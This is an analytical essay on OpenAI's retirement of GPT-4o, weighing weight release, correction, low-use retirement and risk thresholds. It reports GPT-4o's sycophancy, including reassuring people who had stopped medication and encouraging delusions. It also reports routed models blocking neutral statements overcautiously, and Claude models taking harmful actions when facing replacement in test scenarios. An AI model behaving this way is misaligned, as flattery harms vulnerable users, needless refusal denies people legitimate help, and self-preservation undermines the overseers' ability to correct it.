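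Campaigners also complained that, while GPT-4o was still on sale, they were not getting it when they selected it. According to *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, replies labelled "4o" could come from GPT-5, often after a single message, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that this was expected behaviour. OpenAI had announced routing for some sensitive conversations, but the announcement did not tell users which model had written a given reply. People who supported withdrawing GPT-4o could also agree that replies should be labelled accurately.

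Wu argues that developers should consult users and respond to what they learn before a major change, instead of explaining themselves after a protest. Wu's reasons are that users bear the effects of decisions developers make, and that users know things a benchmark misses, such as what a change does to a particular way of working. OpenAI did listen to users in August 2025, but only after it had removed the model.

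Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the campaigners sent thousands of messages to the live chat of the talk show TBPN while Altman was a guest. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were now something to worry about, but did not directly mention the retirement. A formal consultation could have drawn out more, but it would have needed to include randomly chosen users to keep the same committed campaigners from dominating it.

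### The demand for the weights

Campaigners asked for more than "Keep 4o". Wu found an explicit demand in 27,560 posts, and a post could contain more than one. Wu has not yet reported reliability checks for this part of the coding, so the shares below are less certain than those for reasons.

| Demand | Share of posts with any demand |
|---|---|
| Disclosure, explanation and accountability from OpenAI | 46.3% |
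| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| An end to routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| User control over the choice of model | 19.8% |
| An end to stigmatising portrayals of users | 12.9% |
| Recognition of the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12.2% |
| Fair notice, migration periods and replacements | 11.6% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 3.5% |
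| Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

Preservation was a minor demand until March 2026 but became more prominent after access through ChatGPT ended. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition launched on 1 February, asked OpenAI to release the weights under a non-commercial research licence and disputed OpenAI's figure for how few people still chose the model. It had only 472 signatures by October. *Open Source GPT-4o* argued that the model had served neurodivergent users as assistive technology under US disability law. Even if a court accepted that argument, it would support continued access for those users more directly than release of the weights to everyone.

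In late July, according to 量子位, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification. That improved version dated from the month before the sycophantic update, and OpenAI never issued it as a fixed snapshot. On 7 October a long-standing campaigner who posts as BlueBeba published a plan for "archival open weights". OpenAI would adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, but keep its training data, training methods and internal tools. BlueBeba compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. OpenAI would also no longer have to run the model for anyone.

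Nobody can recall published weights. The State of AI explains that restrictions on an API work because someone owns the server, whereas published weights are already on other people's machines. In July 2026, a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia urged the US government to support open-weight models but, according to AskFuzz, conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions may be difficult to trace or reverse.

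Publishing GPT-4o would also prevent OpenAI from using the rollbacks and routing it has relied on, because it could not control copies running on other people's computers. Suppose researchers found next year that GPT-4o often encourages people to stop psychiatric medication. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it, and the people most attached to the old behaviour would be the least likely to. Someone else could also train the model to flatter users even more and sell it as a companion.

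Publishing the weights might also give users less than they hope. *Open Source GPT-4o* estimates that the model has 200 to 500 billion parameters. At the common size of two bytes per parameter, it would need 400 to 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to use it through a hosting company, with whatever safeguards that company chose. The weights would also come without users' stored memories or OpenAI's system prompt.

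Campaigners reply that OpenAI has already accepted the risk of irreversible release. It published the weights of other models in August 2025, and *Open weights and AI for all* (OpenAI, 2025) called this a major step towards making advanced AI more open. The July coalition adds that OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. BlueBeba accuses the company of calling the model obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to withhold forever. OpenAI was still selling older versions through the API in October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the model is too dangerous for any adult to use.

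These replies are persuasive about hackers and terrorists, to whom a 2024 model would offer little that newer open models don't, but weaker about sycophancy. The low ratings concerned other dangers, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the March 2025 version. The campaigners also have trouble arguing that publication would add little risk, because they insist that no other model is like GPT-4o. If its effect on people is unique, its harms may be unique too. They can answer that only its warmth is special, but that assumes the warmth can be separated from the harm, which is disputed. Continued sales through the API don't settle the matter either, since OpenAI can end those sales.

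As a fallback, the July coalition asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the model. The objection about recall does not apply to this request, because nobody would be using a stored model. If the petition's estimate of the model's size is right, the weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so the main cost would be guarding them against theft. OpenAI could also let researchers study the preserved model, or restore it to some users if the evidence came to favour that. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asked only that OpenAI disclose whether it keeps or deletes the weights of retired models. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' demands as of 11 October 2026.

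## The case for correcting a model instead of withdrawing it

As long as OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights on its own servers, it can change how the model behaves without withdrawing it. People who favour correction think a developer should try this first and withdraw a model only as a last resort, because a fault usually affects a small share of conversations, whereas withdrawal ends all of them. For example, a novelist would lose the model she writes with because it had given someone else bad advice about lithium. OpenAI took the corrective approach with GPT-4o from April 2025 until it announced the model's retirement in January 2026, apart from a few days in August 2025.

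### Steps short of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out a detailed version of this approach before the dispute began. It takes the way cybersecurity teams respond to attacks and adapts it for AI developers who discover after release that a model is dangerous. It divides the possible corrections into five kinds.

| Correction | Examples | Preparation it needs |
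|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block known abusers, or admit only approved customers | A way to verify who users are |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of messages per hour | A list of critical customers, such as emergency services, to exempt |
| Limits on features | Filter replies, reset long sessions, or retrain the model to remove a dangerous skill | Monitoring that recognises dangerous content, and tests that a repair has caused no new faults |
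| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from other software | Terms of use that allow the ban, and knowledge of what customers do with the model |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power, or destroy it | Substitutes for customers, contracts that permit shutdown, and a decision on who may order it |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering replies, and a high one for shutdown, which can break products that customers have built on the model. These thresholds order the responses from mild to severe, but a developer can combine them and need not try them in order. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a night-shift security team shuts a model down while the chief executive is asleep, because a partial shutdown has failed and nobody knows the cause.

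They also worried that companies would become less willing to shut models down as more products came to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for well over a year when OpenAI first tried to remove it.

O'Brien and colleagues planned for catastrophes, such as several million deaths. They were unsure whether corrections would work against harms that build up without a clear incident, and the harm from a model that flatters people for months seems closer to that kind than to a cyberattack. The results of OpenAI's attempt to correct GPT-4o are therefore a better guide than their plan.

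### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that combined several changes to GPT-4o, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

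A modest change in weighting can make training favour flattery over candour. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering reply two points above the candid one. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and clicks for 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, and training begins to favour it even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

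OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions on users. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

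Before launch, staff also tried the model by hand, and accounts of what they found differ. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the journalists' sources are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning and might also have overruled one from a better automated test. On both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because users had reacted favourably to it.

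Users complained almost immediately after the launch. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it said the idea had potential. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, the model also reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI monitored the update for two days and by Sunday 27 April had decided that it wasn't good enough. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours so that the service would stay stable. People who favour correction think the process should work roughly like this. OpenAI removed the faulty version in less than a week, ChatGPT stayed available throughout, and users had little time to become attached to the version they were losing.

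OpenAI then changed its launch rules to make behaviour faults grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before release, test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

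These rules would probably have stopped HH if OpenAI had followed them. But OpenAI did not specify who could order a block, which O'Brien and colleagues think a developer should settle in advance. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. OpenAI also continued to train on approval. In its first statement on the rollback, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should penalise flattery that users later regret, but not flattery they never recognise. OpenAI had also launched the restored version under its old rules.

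### Routing, parental controls and age prediction

Unlike a rollback, routing let a subscriber use GPT-4o to write a short story but get a reply from another model in a crisis. OpenAI chose reasoning models for those replies because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. By late September 2025, routing applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress, according to the Turley statement that Willison reproduced.

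Even a fairly accurate router will move many harmless messages to the safer model, because dangerous messages are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages need the safer model, and the router moves 90 of them plus 1% of the rest. It then moves 999 harmless messages, so about eleven of every twelve switches are unnecessary. OpenAI could make the router less sensitive, but the router would then miss more people in danger.

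This may explain some of what a user called Lex found in a technical review that The Decoder reported. The router often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model. It also switched models when users asked about the model's own persona or awareness, which looks more like a deliberate rule than an error.

OpenAI announced parental controls at the same time as routing. A parent can link their account to the account of a child aged 13 or over, turn off memory and chat history, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. Stricter rules for replies apply to the linked account by default. These controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager accepts the link. Age prediction can reach teenagers whose parents haven't set up the controls, but it will treat some adults as children and miss some children.

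The evidence for retraining is better than the evidence for any of these measures. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, wrote guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and retrained GPT-5 to follow them. It then compared the new version with the GPT-5 of 15 August 2025, and asked clinicians to compare the new version with GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use, since August | Compliant replies in hard automated tests, August version and new version | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
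|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

In about two months, OpenAI turned a model that failed most of the hard mental health tests into one that passed more than 90% of them. This is a strong argument against withdrawing a model because of its first results. But the automated scores may exaggerate the gain, because the same guides shaped both the training and the grading. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, though the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of them.

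OpenAI's figures on flattery, as reported in PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér*, also support retraining. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

But all these results are for GPT-5, so they don't show that OpenAI repaired GPT-4o. Users who chose GPT-4o benefited only when the router sent their messages to the newer model. If the router redirected 80% of the hard conversations (a guess) and the replacement was as good as the model the clinicians rated, their ratings suggest that undesired replies in hard conversations would have fallen by roughly 31% to 42%. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but most of the undesired replies would remain.

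OpenAI has not separately reported the effect of routing. Its announcement of the parental controls contains no results because it came before their release. There is little public evidence that the parental controls or age prediction protected anyone.

### Where corrections fall short

A rollback can only be as good as the version it restores. In April 2025, OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote then that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further but did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG appears to be the version whose weights the July 2026 coalition asked OpenAI to publish.

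The fault may have begun before the April update. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of replies. If users' approval had shaped the model over several updates, undoing the last one would leave the effects of the earlier ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A rollback can fix that only if it restores a version from before the problem began.

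O'Brien and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and suggest that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it can't tell whether going back would solve the problem. OpenAI had at least one other option, since it still offered the November 2024 snapshot through the API. Putting that version into ChatGPT might have reduced the sycophancy but made ChatGPT less capable. OpenAI chose how far back to go partly to keep the model competitive, so the disappointing rollback doesn't show that GPT-4o couldn't be corrected.

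Filters and routers are weakest against harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the woman with bipolar disorder talks to the model every evening for six weeks. She mentions that she needs less sleep, then that she has an idea for a business, then that she has put her savings into it, and finally that the pills make her dull. No single message would look like an emergency, though a friend who had heard them all would be worried. A classifier (a program that sorts messages by type), such as the one Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5, can more easily detect danger that is evident in a single request.

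In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. GPT-5 did not fully solve this. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told the New York Times that GPT-5 gave much more specific advice but could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

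OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In simulated long conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, the gains on the default model were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

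This work weakens the claim that nobody can correct for slow drift. But it came three months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it covered self-harm and violence, not delusion or dependence. OpenAI also had to train its models to use the summaries, so GPT-4o would probably have needed retraining too.

O'Brien and colleagues list two cruder remedies that require no detection. A developer can reset a conversation after a set number of messages, or reduce how much earlier text the model can use. Either would limit drift in GPT-4o as well as in a newer model, but it would also interrupt the continuity that many campaigners gave as their reason for wanting the model. Those campaigners might see little difference between correction and withdrawal.

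Routing angered users for a similar reason, and secrecy made the anger worse. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that subscribers could not turn the system off, and that one called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Turley said that ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked, but users would think to ask only if they already suspected a switch. Labeling every reply with the model's name would have ended the secrecy. Some people in danger might have learned from the labels which words to avoid, but users had identified the stricter model anyway, so hiding the switch gained OpenAI little.

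A label would not have satisfied people who objected to the switch itself. The Decoder reported complaints from neurodivergent users and people under stress who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts. They said they now saw more blocked content and more overcautious reactions to neutral statements, and that the chatbot lost track of conversations more often. These problems arose even though GPT-4o was still in the menu, so a fair comparison with withdrawal has to count them.

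Developers also have commercial reasons to keep correcting a popular model when they should withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that lost revenue and fear of competitors may lead companies to set the bar for action too high. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told OpenAI's staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Internally, however, OpenAI officials explained GPT-4o's retirement by saying that its harms were difficult to contain.

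Both statements could be true, since Altman was talking about ChatGPT as a whole and the officials were talking about one model within it. But a company's assurance that its product is safer is poor evidence that an older model some customers still choose is safe.

### When withdrawal becomes the remaining choice

The case for withdrawal depends on the harm that remains after correction. Suppose a model with no safeguards would seriously harm 100 people a month and routing would prevent 50 of those cases. Withdrawal would prevent 70, 20 more than routing, because the other 30 people would come to harm with whatever they used instead. The developer has to weigh those 20 cases, not all 100, against what everyone else would lose by going from a restricted model to none, which is less than they would lose if the model were unrestricted.

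If a correction also prevented 70 cases, withdrawal would have no safety advantage. Withdrawal is therefore the remaining choice only when every alternative fails. This means that no earlier version is both safer and still worth using, that filters and routing miss too many dangerous conversations or catch them only by disrupting a great many harmless ones, and that retraining either leaves the fault in place or removes the qualities people value along with it. The users who leave must also be likely to end up with something safer.

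By this standard, OpenAI did not publicly establish that GPT-4o was beyond correction. The March version was a poor one to roll back to, and OpenAI published no results for a retrained GPT-4o or for routing. But it also gave the public no good reason to believe its corrections were enough. If such uncertainty always justifies another patch, a developer can keep a harmful model running indefinitely by not testing it.

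O'Brien and colleagues want developers to meet an "extremely high bar" before restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with testing that ideally involves outsiders. A model that could help someone shut down a hospital should therefore be offline while its developer tries to repair it. GPT-4o's harms were not catastrophic in this way, and the people it helped had a claim to keep using it while OpenAI tried to correct it, provided that the attempt had a deadline. When OpenAI introduced routing in September 2025, it could have set a maximum rate of undesired replies in conversations begun with GPT-4o and promised to retire the model if the rate still exceeded that limit on a stated date.

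## The case for waiting until few people use it: OpenAI's stated reasons

In its notice of 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o: newer models now had the qualities users had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Both reasons rest on the view that a developer should keep a model while many people depend on it, and retire it once a replacement is ready and most people have switched. Nobody then has to prove that the model harmed anyone, or that the people who love it are mistaken.

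Most models already have few users when developers retire them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells API access to most developers' models. The typical model had 2.5% of its peak share of revenue when its developer gave final notice, and about 1% at shutdown. OpenAI's first attempt to remove GPT-4o, in August 2025, was unusual because the model had been ChatGPT's default until that day.

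### When low use is a good reason

The number of users matters because some costs of keeping a model do not shrink as people leave. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in line with the number of models a company serves. Old models also tie up scarce hardware, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out, and someone has to watch them for faults. Put simply, a model is worth keeping if

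n × (b − h) > F

Here n is the number of users, b is the average extra benefit per user compared with the next best model, h is the average extra harm per user, and F is the fixed cost of keeping the model in service. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that b is 5, h is 1 and F is 2 million. Retiring the model is then reasonable only when it has fewer than 500,000 users.

Now suppose h is 6. The left side is negative however many people use the model, and most negative when the model is most popular. With 100 million users the net harm is 100 million units, and with 800,000 it is 800,000. A developer who waits for use to fall therefore lets most of the harm happen first. Low use is a good reason to retire a harmless model that costs too much to run, but waiting for low use makes little sense if the model is harmful.

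The averages also change as people leave, because those who stay tend to gain most from the model or find it hardest to give up. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a leading model loses half its share of programming traffic in nine weeks but takes 29 weeks to lose half its share of role-play traffic. Their data do not cover ChatGPT, but if companionship use declines as slowly as role-play, a developer who waits for use to fall will wait longest to withdraw the models people are most attached to.

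Waiting still has some merit even when a model does some harm. People who leave for something better do not need to be forced out, and they are less likely to look for a sycophantic rival model. Whether waiting is worth the harm done in the meantime depends on how large the harm is and how quickly users move to the successor.

### What OpenAI said in August and in January

In August 2025, Turley explained the original removal to Heath in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. He said OpenAI had wanted to make ChatGPT simpler and that the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing". Most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only used the default model, and ordinary users, who he said were "coming for a product, not a set of models", found it overwhelming to choose among several.

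OpenAI restored GPT-4o because subscribers complained. Total use of ChatGPT had risen since GPT-5's release, according to Turley, so that number alone would not have revealed a problem. Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much users cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, as Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI brings back GPT-4o after user revolt*. In a post that Willison quoted, Altman said of GPT-4o that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it", but he did not say how low use would have to fall.

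OpenAI had already discussed harm publicly. Shortly before GPT-5's release, it acknowledged in another passage Willison quoted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Days after the release, Altman wrote that a small percentage of users could not clearly distinguish reality from fiction or role-play. In the same post, which Kellogg reproduced, he said that OpenAI valued users' freedom but felt responsible for how it introduced new risks.

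OpenAI mentioned none of this in its January notice. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move important uses, such as creative ideation, and preferred the model's style and warmth. It added that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that most use had since shifted to GPT-5.2. Retiring old models would let the company concentrate on the ones most people used.

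OpenAI's argument from low use is consistent with what Altman had said in August. Its argument about replacements is weaker, because OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after it retired GPT-4o. A subscriber who had settled on GPT-5.1 as the nearest substitute had to switch again within a month. Someone who mainly wants a consistent personality needs a good replacement that will also last.

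### What 0.1% of users means

Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is many people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the notes to an interview with Altman by Cheung (2025), *The State of AI with Rowan Cheung*, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. The number would be smaller if OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users, which its notice doesn't make clear.

Most of those 800 million people could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only subscribers had access to it. OpenAI's notice does not give the number of subscribers, but suppose that 5% of users paid:

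800 million × 5% = 40 million people who could choose GPT-4o

800,000 ÷ 40 million = 2%

On this assumption, 0.1% of all users is 2% of eligible users. The figure would be 1% if 10% of users paid, and 4% if 2.5% did. It is the same whether OpenAI counted weekly or daily users, provided the paying share is the same in both groups.

OpenAI's 0.1% is a daily figure, so it also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only on other days. If each user chose it on two days a week, 800,000 users a day would mean 2.8 million different people over the week, or 7% of the assumed 40 million subscribers.

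OpenAI's design choices probably lowered the figure further. Subscribers had to select GPT-4o in a submenu for each new chat, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's February 2026 report. Even then, routing replaced some of GPT-4o's replies with another model's. Some people who preferred GPT-4o will have stopped selecting it. Heavy use of GPT-4o before August 2025 was likewise weak evidence that people preferred it, because they got it by default.

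Comparing GPT-4o with other old models that subscribers had to seek out would be more informative. OpenAI kept two of them, o3 and GPT-4.5, until the summer of 2026. When it announced their retirement, it said both had limited usage. It gave no percentages, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4o was less popular than those two models.

Even 7% of subscribers is a small minority, so the figure supports OpenAI's claim that most people had moved on. That would be enough to justify retiring an unremarkable old model. But the figure doesn't show that the people who remained had an adequate substitute, and it has no bearing on whether GPT-4o was hurting them.

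### The reason missing from the notice

The notice also omits the difficulty of containing GPT-4o's harms, which OpenAI officials had cited in private. People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that this was "in part" the reason for it. Their account is second-hand, but it fits what Altman had said in public. On an October 2025 livestream, he acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users and promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now. He hoped that OpenAI would eventually build models people liked more.

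So Altman was applying the replacement view to a model he believed was doing harm. That is coherent if he thought paying adults gained more than they lost, or that another sudden removal would hurt people. It is harder to defend if he thought GPT-4o did more harm than good, because waiting would have prolonged that harm.

The timing suggests that OpenAI had mixed motives. It retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5 on the same day as GPT-4o, which looks routine. But GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, as Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, and the company had tried to remove it once before. The harm gave OpenAI a reason to retire the model, and low use may have determined when it could do so without another backlash from users.

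### Does continued API access undercut a safety motive?

GPT-4o remained in the API after it left ChatGPT. Critics can ask why OpenAI kept selling the model to developers if it thought the model was dangerous.

The best reply is that the danger depends on who uses the model and how. In ChatGPT, a lonely or manic person could talk to GPT-4o every night with nobody else involved, and the model could remember earlier conversations. Through the API, most people use a model inside another company's product, such as a customer-service tool, and that company sets the instructions and can add safeguards. OpenAI also soon withdrew the API version closest to ChatGPT's, a text-only chat model that VentureBeat distinguished from the full GPT-4o, which stayed available. The remaining snapshots dated from 2024, before the updates that drew most of the complaints about sycophancy.

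That reply holds for the average user but is weaker for the most attached. In August 2025, Willison predicted "a small but determined rush" to other chat services built on the API. By February 2026, some users were building their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. People who do this are probably unusually attached to the model, and their versions may lack ChatGPT's parental controls or routing.

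OpenAI's API schedule also gives little sign of a safety motive. OpenAI announced the retirement of the chat version before it had any public plan to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In October 2026 it announced the retirement of the last GPT-4o snapshots in the same entry as GPT-4.1 and two smaller models. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), it named a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement for them all.

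Continued access is still compatible with a wish to reduce harm among ChatGPT's subscribers, but it is no evidence of one.

### Notice, and keeping the weights

A developer retiring a model because few people use it rarely needs to hurry, since it can give the remaining users another month or two at modest cost. The fifteen days that campaigners objected to were short compared with the time given in other retirements, including OpenAI's own later ones.

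| Model and service | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, June 2026 | 30 days |
| OpenAI o3 in ChatGPT, August 2026 | 90 days |
| Claude Opus 3 in Anthropic's API, January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's API, January 2027 | 60 days |

Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, while OpenAI promises six months for its main models. But Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the earliest date on which it could retire each current model. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will remain available until at least 9 November 2027. Such a date helps customers decide whether to rely on a model in the first place, which a retirement notice comes too late to do.

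Longer notice seems to help programmers switch before a model shuts down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined thousands of changes that programmers made to public software after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced that a model or service would end. An estimated 82% of the moves to a replacement came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had notices of 60 to 114 days, and about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by roughly 60%. Notice may not explain all of this difference, because leaving the OpenAI service required programmers to rewrite their code, which may have made them plan ahead. Some late moves were also not emergencies, because the software was not in active use.

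Most ChatGPT subscribers have less to prepare than programmers do, but Kim's results suggest that if they get little time, most of those who have work to move will move it too late.

However much notice users get, retiring a model does less lasting damage if the developer can undo it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of models it has released and of those it has used heavily inside the company. Its reasons include the losses to users who value a particular model, the value of old models to researchers, and the possibility that models have interests. It also cites safety, because some Claude models took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and keeps the record. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's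 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* judged that the promise went beyond anything other AI labs had done. The promise covers only storing the weights, though Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after retiring it, and to API customers on request. Anthropic hopes to restore public access to past models generally but gives no date. Preservation lets Anthropic reverse a retirement, but users benefit only if it chooses to do so.

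Even so, a developer that stores a model's weights should need less evidence before withdrawing it over a safety concern, because it can restore the model if the withdrawal was a mistake. Users would then lose the model for some months rather than forever, and the developer could use those months to test whether the concern was justified. OpenAI brought a model back within days in August 2025. If it had publicly promised to keep GPT-4o's weights, it could have described the 2026 retirement as open to revision, which might have mattered to people who thought they were losing the model for good.

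### What is lost when the safety reason goes unstated

OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave safety out of its notice. It was facing lawsuits over GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would have quoted any new admission. A notice about delusion and dependency might also have humiliated people who loved the model and had not been harmed by it. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had discussed how to announce the retirement in a way that respected users.

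OpenAI had already published the relevant evidence, which weakens the legal worry. It could have cited its clinicians' ratings from October 2025, which favoured the updated GPT-5 over GPT-4o in sensitive conversations, as one reason for the decision. It also could have done this without blaming its users. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI named the fault, explained what its tests had missed and promised new tests, and the criticism fell on the company.

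The people who most needed a safety explanation were those GPT-4o had misled. A car recall tells owners to have their brakes checked, but discontinuing a model because of poor sales does not. A man whom GPT-4o had encouraged to believe he had made a great scientific discovery learned in January that OpenAI was retiring the model because few people used it. That explanation gave him no new reason to doubt what GPT-4o had told him, and it gave a company running a companion app on GPT-4o through the API no new reason to check its users' conversations.

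The official reason also focused public debate on the 0.1% figure, which OpenAI had offered as evidence and campaigners disputed. If harm was part of the real reason, disproving the figure would not have addressed it. Users who might have accepted a safety case had none to assess, and some concluded that the company was hiding something.

OpenAI also missed a chance to say what it would do about a harmful model that remained popular. If its next chatbot turned out to encourage delusions in a few users, but a third of subscribers chose it every day, the reasons OpenAI gave in January would support keeping it, because use would be high and no replacement would have won people over. Yet the concern its officials raised in private would support withdrawing it sooner than GPT-4o, because many more people would be exposed.

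## The case for risk thresholds set in advance

A risk threshold is a rule, set in advance, that commits a developer to withdrawing a model if it exceeds a stated level of harm. OpenAI could have set one before it had a harmful but popular chatbot. In 2024, for example, it could have promised to withdraw any model that encouraged delusions in more than one in every thousand conversations with users who showed signs of mania, however many people liked it. If a model then exceeded that rate, staff would have had to check the measurement, but they would not have had to weigh users' devotion against harm in the middle of a protest.

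People who favour thresholds distrust decisions made under pressure. By the time a fault becomes clear, a company has revenue and a reputation tied to the model, and some users love it. Before release, both the company and its users have less to lose from a strict rule. Published thresholds also let users find out what would end their access before they come to depend on a model. A company that follows a published rule is also harder to accuse of hiding its real reasons.

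*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers should set risk thresholds in advance, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer first states the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and sets the measurable level of protection required if that sign reaches a given level. If the developer can't provide that protection, it pauses development or deployment.

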